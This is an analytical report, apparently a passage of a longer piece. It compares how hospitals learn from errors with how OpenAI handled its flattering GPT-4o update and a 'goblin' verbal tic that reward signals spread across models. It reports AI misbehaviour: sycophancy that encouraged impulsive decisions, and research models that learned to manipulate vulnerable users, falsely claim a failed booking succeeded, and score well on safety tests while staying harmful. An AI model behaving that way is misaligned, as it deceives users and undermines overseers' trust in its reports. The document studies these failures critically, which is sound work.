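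Hospitals also carry out only 45% to 70% of the actions they agree on, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. If Victorian hospitals carried out strong recommendations at that rate, only about one in 20 of all their recommendations would have put a strong remedy in place. The true share could be lower, because a strong remedy such as rebuilding a room costs more than a weak one such as sending an email.

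There is much less evidence on recurrence. Over the eight years, the New York hospital investigated 25 cases in which surgeons had left an object inside a patient, 13 medication errors, and nine procedures done on the wrong part of the body or otherwise wrongly performed. Surgeons kept leaving objects behind throughout the period, despite an investigation each time. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the remedies. They may well be right, but they did not compare errors that received strong remedies with those that received weak ones, and they could not examine each solution in context. Some of the 25 investigations may have proposed no remedy. The hospital also performed about 35,000 operations a year, so three objects a year is roughly one in 11,000 operations, and even a good remedy might not have brought that to zero.

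### Vincristine: warnings compared with a different container

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord by mistake, it irreversibly destroys nerve tissue, and the patient usually dies over days or weeks. The mistake is easy to make because many patients with leukaemia also need a different drug injected into the spine. Pharmacies used to supply both drugs in small syringes of similar size, and often delivered them together.

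For years the main defence was a warning. US standards required each syringe to have a label and an outer wrapper saying that the drug was fatal if given by any route other than intravenous. FLASCO's *FDA Updates Vinca Alkaloid Labeling for Preparation in Intravenous Infusion Bags Only* reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, twice strengthened the warnings in the drug's official instructions. Deaths continued despite these warnings. According to Relias Media's *Joint Commission issues alert on vincristine administration*, a health worker could remove the wrapper before the syringe reached the doctor, and the fittings on spinal and intravenous lines could be identical, so nothing stopped the wrong syringe from connecting. A pharmacy could also forget the label, and at least one patient died after this happened.

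The alternative was to stop using syringes for the drug. A pharmacist can dilute vincristine in a minibag, a small infusion bag that hangs from a stand and drips into a vein. The bag doesn't look like a spinal injection and holds too much fluid for one. ECRI's *Due to ISMP advocacy vincristine labeling and packaging changed* reports that more than 140 people are known to have died after vincristine was given into the spine by syringe, and that no case of the same error has been reported with a minibag.

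That comparison needs some care because nobody has published how many doses patients received by each method. The error is so rare that zero cases in a few thousand doses would mean little. Hospitals that switched early may also have been more careful in general. But the case for the minibag also rests on how it works. It is easy to see how the bag prevents the mistake, and it does so even when staff are tired, new or distracted, which is when warnings fail.

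A spinal needle with a connector that doesn't fit intravenous syringes would block the error at a later point. It would protect patients even in a hospital that still used vincristine syringes, unless a pharmacist drew the drug into a spinal syringe by mistake. The two designs work best together, since each prevents a mistake that the other allows.

Even a strong remedy took a long time to spread. The Joint Commission was recommending minibags for vincristine in 2005, but the FDA removed syringe preparation from the drug's instructions only in 2020. In a 2021 survey cited by the Joint Commission (2023), 94% of hospitals said they always put vincristine in a minibag. The other 6% did not fully comply more than 15 years after the recommendation, and the share among all hospitals may be higher, because those that answer safety surveys may be better than average.

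### England's attempt to investigate less and learn more

England has tried to improve the investigations themselves. Its old rules required hospitals to investigate every serious incident. In August 2022 the NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which lets organisations choose which incidents to study in depth. They are meant to examine how equipment, tasks, surroundings and management interact, rather than look for a root cause. The framework became mandatory for NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, in autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*).

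Challinor and colleagues compared reports from one mental health trust before and after the change. The trust completed 28 investigations in a year under the old rules and seven in a year under the new ones. The researchers scored the quality of all seven new reports and a random seven of the old ones, and graded every recommendation.

The new reports showed more involvement of patients and families and more attention to systems, and the average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2. The comparison is partly circular, because the NHS scoring tool was designed to check for the features that the new framework calls for. The recommended remedies hardly changed. Administrative measures such as training, reminders and new policies, the weakest category, made up 82% of recommendations in the old reports and 89% in the new ones.

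The number of recommendations in the two stronger categories did rise slightly, though, from ten to 15 across seven reports. The number of weak ones rose from 47 to 121, as the new reports made about 19 recommendations each, compared with eight in the old ones. A manager reading a new report has to find about two stronger recommendations among 17 weak ones. With so few reports, the difference could be due to chance, or to the incidents, since all seven new reports concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths and the old ones covered a wider range. Challinor and colleagues did not measure whether anyone carried out the recommendations or whether similar incidents happened again.

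Inexperience may explain some of this. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, by HSSIB, England's national body for investigating healthcare safety, reports that many staff had learned the vocabulary of systems analysis but applied it superficially. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 (about 30%) had finished it. HSSIB based the report on interviews with its own investigators and teachers, who see many organisations but also stand to benefit from more training. A national evaluation, the Response Study, was due to run until May 2026 and should give a broader picture than one trust can.

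### Showing clinicians their own results

Audit and feedback has much better evidence behind it as a way to change what clinicians do. Someone measures how often clinicians follow a standard, such as prescribing the recommended drug, and shows them the result. This method measures ordinary practice, so it doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident.

Cochrane's latest *Audit and feedback* review covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Feedback increased the share of patients for whom doctors did the right thing by a median of 2.7 percentage points, or by an average of 6.2 points when larger trials were given more weight (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors were doing the right thing for 60 patients in every 100, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66. For about a quarter of the outcomes, practice did not improve or got worse.

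The effects were larger when clinicians had more room to improve and received figures for their own work instead of their team's. They were also larger when clinicians were compared with top performers instead of the average, received the results from a respected colleague, and were given a specific plan for what to do next. Unexpectedly, the effects were smaller when feedback was repeated. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Direct comparisons within trials do support showing clinicians how they compare with their peers and helping them identify the most important problems.

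A gain of a few points is worth having for a common treatment but would be far too small for vincristine, where even one error in 10,000 doses is unacceptable. Feedback also needs frequent events to measure, and most clinicians will never see a spinal vincristine injection.

### Six questions for judging any pipeline

The hospital research suggests six questions to ask about any system meant to turn failures into lasting changes. The evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

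1. *How are cases chosen?* England's old criteria for a serious incident ran to almost two pages but, as *Closing investigations* explains, focused on harmful outcomes. Severity is partly luck, and a near miss can have the same cause as a death. There is good evidence that voluntary reports miss many events, but none here that a particular way of choosing cases leads to fewer repeats.

2. *Does the analysis reach system causes?* Investigations that stop at human error tend to produce reminders. The English comparison suggests that a better analysis is not enough to produce stronger remedies, so the support for this question is moderate at best.

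3. *Who owns the fix?* ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, advises hospitals to make sure each owner knows about the task and to meet within 60 days to review progress. This is professional advice. The high completion rate at the Dutch cancer department's conference is weak evidence in the same direction.

4. *How strong is the fix?* The engineering argument is convincing and vincristine is a good example of it, but no trials have compared strong and weak remedies after similar incidents.

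5. *Who measures recurrence?* ASHRM recommends checking for 12 to 18 months that staff still follow the plan. They can follow it perfectly while the error continues, so someone also has to count the error. For rare events even 18 months is short. The New York hospital would expect about five objects left in patients over that time, and has roughly a 15% chance of seeing two or fewer with no improvement at all. The need for this question follows from simple logic, and hospitals' main failing is that they seldom ask it.

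6. *Do those who reported hear back?* Peerally and colleagues say that feedback after investigations works poorly and leaves staff disenchanted. The Cochrane trials show that feedback can change practice, but they tested telling clinicians about their own performance, which is different from telling a nurse what happened to a report. The support is therefore indirect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

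Hospitals have to introduce a remedy one building at a time, which is why minibags took so long to spread, whereas a change to a model's weights reaches every copy. Retraining staff is a weak remedy because people forget, leave and have bad days, and because each hospital has to repeat it. Retraining a model avoids these problems until a new version replaces that model, but the fix may still fail in unfamiliar situations, so it is a weaker remedy than the minibag. The hospital ranking applies better to the software around the model, where a system prompt resembles a warning label and a permission resembles a connector that doesn't fit.

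A developer that has kept the conversation and the surrounding data can also run the same case hundreds of times with and without a fix. A hospital cannot repeat an operation with one lens in the room and then with two. It has to wait for new patients, and rare errors may take years to count. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a hospital for not knowing whether its remedy works, at least on the cases it has already seen.

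The disadvantage of changing a model's weights is that it can have effects far from the original problem. Hospital remedies create new risks too, but usually close to the work that changed. A new drug container, for example, may confuse the people who handle that drug, but teaching nurses about vincristine won't make them worse at taking blood pressure. In a model, the same weights contribute to answers on every subject, so training it to handle medical questions more cautiously could also make it refuse harmless requests about cooking.

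## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make the model more helpful in ChatGPT but also made it flatter people. It praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them in situations that call for a correction or a caveat. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them relied on it for very personal advice.

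OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared this account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

### From rollout to rollback

- *Thursday 24 April.* OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
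- *Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.* Staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- *Monday 28 April.* OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

When OpenAI rolled back the update, it returned to its March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the company's leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

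### How user ratings changed the reward

When OpenAI trains a model, it combines several reward signals that reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

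Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

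For example, a user might plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and ask for an opinion. Of two possible answers, one points out the risks and the other calls the plan brave. The main score rates each answer's overall quality, and the user-rating score predicts how likely the user is to give it a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main score | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
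|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher as long as user ratings count for less than a third of the total. Suppose two teams each propose moving 20% of the weight from the main score to a measure that tracks user approval. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so each passes when tested separately. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, and training then favours answers like it.

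### Why the review missed it

OpenAI checked new versions in four ways before release. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Expert staff talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

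The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the new reward signal encouraged. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on it.

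OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. The company launched the update anyway because the user data was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

Press reports describe a clearer warning about the update, which the company called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to Khaleej Times' reprint of the New York Times article. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary, that team found it too sycophantic, and managers approved it to prioritise engagement.

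The remedy depends on whether anyone had identified the fault before launch. If nobody had, a sycophancy test would address the problem, but if experts had named it and managers overruled them, OpenAI also needed to change who could stop a launch. The Decoder's account is second-hand and OpenAI is describing its own mistake, so neither account is conclusive.

Managers could not reasonably cancel every release that made a tester uneasy, but they could have delayed this one while staff graded a few hundred answers from the A/B test to measure how common the flattery was.

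### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements, OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good;
- give expert spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
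- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- revise how it uses feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counts heavily.

### Sycophancy scores after the incident

The best evidence of a lasting fix is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model it released that August. OpenAI went beyond the system-prompt patch and trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal.

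The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, while GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o version then in use, not the withdrawn update, so GPT-5 reduced sycophancy further than the rollback had.

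OpenAI took these measurements itself and called the A/B results preliminary. A model trained to get a good sycophancy score may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming as candid as its score suggests, and the card does not state whether a different grader produced the published results.

Later system cards make it hard to tell whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) give no sycophancy score, and neither does the safety section of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, has no section on sycophancy.

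OpenAI promised to run these tests but did not promise to publish the results, so it may still be running them. Outsiders, however, cannot use these cards to check whether sycophancy has returned. When GPT-5.1 came out, a commentary titled *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* accused it of flattery (slang: "glazing"), and the addendum has no figure that could confirm or refute the complaint.

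The cards do report on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI also added mental health tests to its standard checks before release, including conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions or mania. A flattering model could do serious harm in such conversations, but these tests would not detect everyday flattery about a business plan or a poem.

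*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI's competitor Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing with something they should question. An AI grader decided whether each answer agreed inappropriately, and it matched the majority human judgement on 92% of a 299-item sample. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

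OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta result strengthens the suspicion that memory can worsen sycophancy. It also means that a model can do well when tested without information about the user and still flatter people whose details it has stored. However, the result is an average over 14 models, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.

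### Can bad behaviour now block a launch?

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because the public doesn't learn of a cancelled release unless the company announces it. The cards do show what OpenAI did when it found in its own tests that a new model was worse in some respect.

GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in offline tests. Measurements on real traffic showed the same, but with low confidence. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, and OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in bad responses in online experiments.

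The August 2026 update is the clearest case. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but again saw no increase online. It released the model and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

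This resembles April 2025, when reassuring data from real users also outweighed a warning. But this time the company published the bad result on release day, which fits its promise to explain known limitations, and its online tests looked for harmful answers, whereas the 2025 test measured whether people liked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored higher on this evaluation than the default model of early May, which scored 83.9%, so a rule that blocked every decline could have kept worse models in use at other times.

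The online tests must be large to detect changes in rare problems, though. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break OpenAI's mental health policy, based on replaying past conversations through the new model. A test would need about 120,000 graded answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of such a rate. OpenAI has more than enough traffic for that, but it does not give sample sizes for the online tests it cited in March and August 2026. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, it warned that its A/B tests were relatively small and gave imprecise estimates for rare problems.

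OpenAI has since required a model to pass some behaviour tests before wider use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's hacking abilities and after an earlier security incident, so they don't show that flattery could stop a launch.

Two other promises are just as difficult to verify, because outsiders cannot see how much weight managers give to spot checks or how much long-term satisfaction counts in the reward. The volunteers would see an alpha phase, but OpenAI promised one only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise.

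### What experiments had already found

Researchers had warned about this risk well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers people preferred.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested training on thumbs ratings about five months before OpenAI's update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each of several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, other AI models gave its answers a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the results.

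Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

In the drug and theft conversations, the researchers then made only some users easy to manipulate. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour could easily go unnoticed in an average satisfaction score or a spot check of typical conversations.

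The attempted remedies did not work well. Mixing safety examples into training hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A low sycophancy score for GPT-5 is therefore encouraging but does not rule out related problems.

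The experiment was harsher than real training in some ways. The researchers based rewards only on user feedback, while OpenAI also used other signals that pushed in the opposite direction. The simulated users' background notes also hinted that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real conversations may contain weaker clues about these traits.

Later work complicates the claim that people simply prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preferences. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often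 equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing does no harm.

Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. When users made invalid moral claims or claims about their relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which asked people in five countries to compare answers for a study of diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the answer that agreed less. Different people judged different answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions, but it suggests that a company can reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whom it asks and how.

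Replacing users with an AI judge does not remove the pressure towards flattery either. In an experiment training a small Llama model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues told the judge to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when they told the judge to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

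### Should developers still train on ratings?

OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It kept using preference data after the incident. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI continuously trains the router, the software that chooses which model answers a question, on signals that include how often users prefer a response. The card does not specify whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still influence the models that write the answers.

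The opposing view is that approval is the wrong target, because training will reinforce any behaviour that wins it. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment supports this view well. Users gave good ratings to a false answer because they could not see the error, not because they were vain or gullible, so more honest ratings would not have fixed the problem.

Much depends on whether users can judge the answer. They can usually tell whether a recipe was easy to follow or a piece of code ran, but they are much worse at judging a medical fact they had to look up or advice whose consequences take months to appear.

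A low weight on ratings helps but may not protect everyone. In the restaurant example, the candid answer scores higher for a typical user if ratings count for 25%. But if another user would rate the candid answer 0.10 and the flattering one 1.00, the totals at that same weight would be 0.63 and 0.70, so the flattering answer would score higher. If the model can distinguish between the two users, training will teach it to be candid with the first and flatter the second, much as it did in the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable.

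Negative feedback is safer when developers use it to find failures without rewarding models for user approval. OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported factual errors, runs new models on them, and has a separate grader with web access check the answers. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5. Users only have to notice that something is wrong. This method works less well for sycophancy, since people who enjoy an answer have little reason to report it.

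## OpenAI's goblin habit: a fault that outlived its first fixes

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it had an earlier version to go back to. A rollback is much less useful when a fault builds up slowly over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

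After GPT-5.1's release, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, which is understandable because a rare word can become 2.75 times as common, a 175% rise, and still be rare. But the rise was unexplained, and OpenAI knew about it only because one employee happened to notice the words.

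### Tracing the habit to one personality

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and the company investigated again. This time it found that the mentions were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting's system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

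Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the others.

OpenAI suspected its training because mentions of goblins had grown from one model to the next, and the system prompt explained only part of the difference between personalities. An internet trend would have affected all the personalities more evenly.

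OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI does not state how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21 (16 out of 21 is 76.2%, and no smaller number of datasets gives a share that rounds to that figure). If the reward had no real bias and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time with 21 datasets. The result is weaker evidence if OpenAI checked many reward signals. With 50 of them, the chance that at least one would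 look this lopsided by luck is roughly even. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the ChatGPT traffic had already pointed to the same personality.

### Why it spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per 100 answers with the prompt, they might triple from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. The habit could therefore spread beyond Nerdy responses while remaining far more common in them.

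Such transfer is possible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. It is not inevitable, though. Williams and colleagues trained a model that manipulated only vulnerable users. One likely difference between the two cases is that the other simulated users rated harmful answers poorly, whereas OpenAI's account describes no penalty for mentioning goblins outside Nerdy.

Two recent papers offer a more general account of how training spreads traits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that anyone can see in the text of an answer, the equation is

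Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. *T*, the average of *s*, is the share of answers with the trait. For each answer, *ω* is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that become more likely tend to be those with the trait.

Suppose one answer in 100 mentions a goblin, and an update makes each of those answers 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.01 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.001, so the share rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. This increase is barely noticeable, but after 25 such updates the share would be almost 11%.

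Under the equation, a trait can spread without being rewarded directly, as long as it is more common in answers that score well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They compare it to a Soviet experiment in which a geneticist bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears.

They tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so a weak model can earn more reward by trusting it. The equation predicted the change to within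 0.033 in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

It is unclear whether the goblins were hitchhikers in this sense. The grader might have rewarded creature words themselves, or it might have rewarded playful answers, which happened to contain more creatures. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, but such answers can differ in many ways besides one word. A better test would be to replace only the word "goblin" in an answer with a plainer word and score the answer again. If the score fell, the grader was rewarding the word. If it stayed the same, another reward for playfulness could bring the goblins back even after OpenAI had removed this one.

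The Price equation also gives only a partial account of how goblin answers spread beyond Nerdy prompts. It can show that they became more likely on ordinary prompts, but not why an update based on Nerdy prompts caused this. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between two saved versions of a model, not to forecast them.

The second paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), concentrates on the causes. Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research wrote it with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that aims to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can remove those pressures. Among other things, it predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments,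 such as seeking reward.

The goblin case fits the general approach well. A trait became more common, OpenAI traced it to a particular training pressure, and it removed that pressure. The case fits the prediction about varied training less well, because mentioning goblins was not a strategy that worked everywhere. As far as OpenAI could tell, training rewarded the habit in one personality, and it then spread to the others. To apply the framework properly, OpenAI would need to estimate how much each reward signal raised goblin mentions on ordinary prompts, which the 76.2% figure does not measure.

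Developers sometimes want traits to spread like this. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from fields including health and education. The good behaviour carried over to situations outside the training. Developers who rely on this transfer for honesty should expect unwanted habits to spread too.

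### How one model passes a habit to the next

A habit can reach a later model if developers reuse an earlier model's outputs as training data, and OpenAI thinks this created a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The model began mentioning goblins more often, some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on those examples made goblins even more likely to appear.

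OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This shows that the data could have passed on the habit, but not how much it contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the new model directly. OpenAI does not separate the two effects, but it could do so by training two copies of a small model, one on the old data without the faulty reward and the other on clean data with it.

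If the reward was the main cause of the habit, removing it protects the next model. But if the main cause was the training data, every stored set of outputs from the affected models could pass the habit on, including sets that other teams may have copied for unrelated projects.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025 but found its source only after launching GPT-5.4, which was out by March 2026. Companies commonly train the next model while the current one is in use, so they can find a fault's cause too late to keep it out of the next model. Restarting GPT-5.5's training just to remove references to goblins would have been hard to justify. If the fault had been dangerous, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the model and relying on a patch.

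### Comparing the four fixes

OpenAI made four changes, which acted at different points.

| Fix | What it could change | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The setting with most of the mentions | The habit in the model's weights |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | Later training | Models already trained with it |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later training | Tics that nobody had identified |
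| Telling GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures | Codex, immediately | GPT-5.5 in other products |

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell in March, but the problem was not over. Mentions would fall by about two-thirds if Nerdy's former users then got goblins at the same rate as everyone else. But GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

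Removing the reward deals with the cause most directly. Filtering also helps because it removes mentions of goblins already in the data, but a word filter can delete a sensible answer about folklore or city pigeons, and it misses any tic not on its list. It also does little about the overfamiliar tone that users originally complained about.

The habit might also survive in data that never mentions goblins. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated outputs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied this with favourite colours, including red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. The student sometimes ended up preferring a colour related to the teacher's favourite over the favourite itself. By analogy, a model trained on data with the goblins filtered out could drift towards another creature. Single-word colour preferences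 are very different from OpenAI's training, though, so the result is a reason to check for other creatures, not evidence that such a drift happened.

The instruction was the only one of the four fixes that OpenAI aimed at GPT-5.5 after the model's training had begun. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI had published that prompt with Codex's code, and it released its explanation later the same week.

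An instruction in Codex does not affect GPT-5.5 when people use it in other programs. Gizmodo reported that Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted what seemed to be chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate agent program. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a single day. One user's logs do not show how common the habit was, but they are what we would expect if it was in the model's weights and the Codex instruction only suppressed it.

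OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction works. It published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, as a joke for users who wanted the creatures back. The command makes the instruction easy to test, since anyone can run the same tasks with and without the instruction and compare how often the creatures appear.

### Do later models still have the habit?

It is unclear whether the habit survives in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, because there seem to be no public counts for either. Models that began training after the investigation should have benefited from the removed reward and the filtered data, but outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's April account whether those changes were enough. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the two models were trained with methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra. If those methods still produce the habit, all three models could have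 it.

A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the habit has gone. Users may have stopped finding goblins worth posting about, and an instruction like the one in Codex could hide the habit. A useful test would leave out any such instruction, include requests for a playful style, where the habit was strongest, and count other creatures as well as goblins. If 3,000 answers to those playful requests contained no irrelevant creatures, the rule of three would put the rate for such requests below about one in 1,000.

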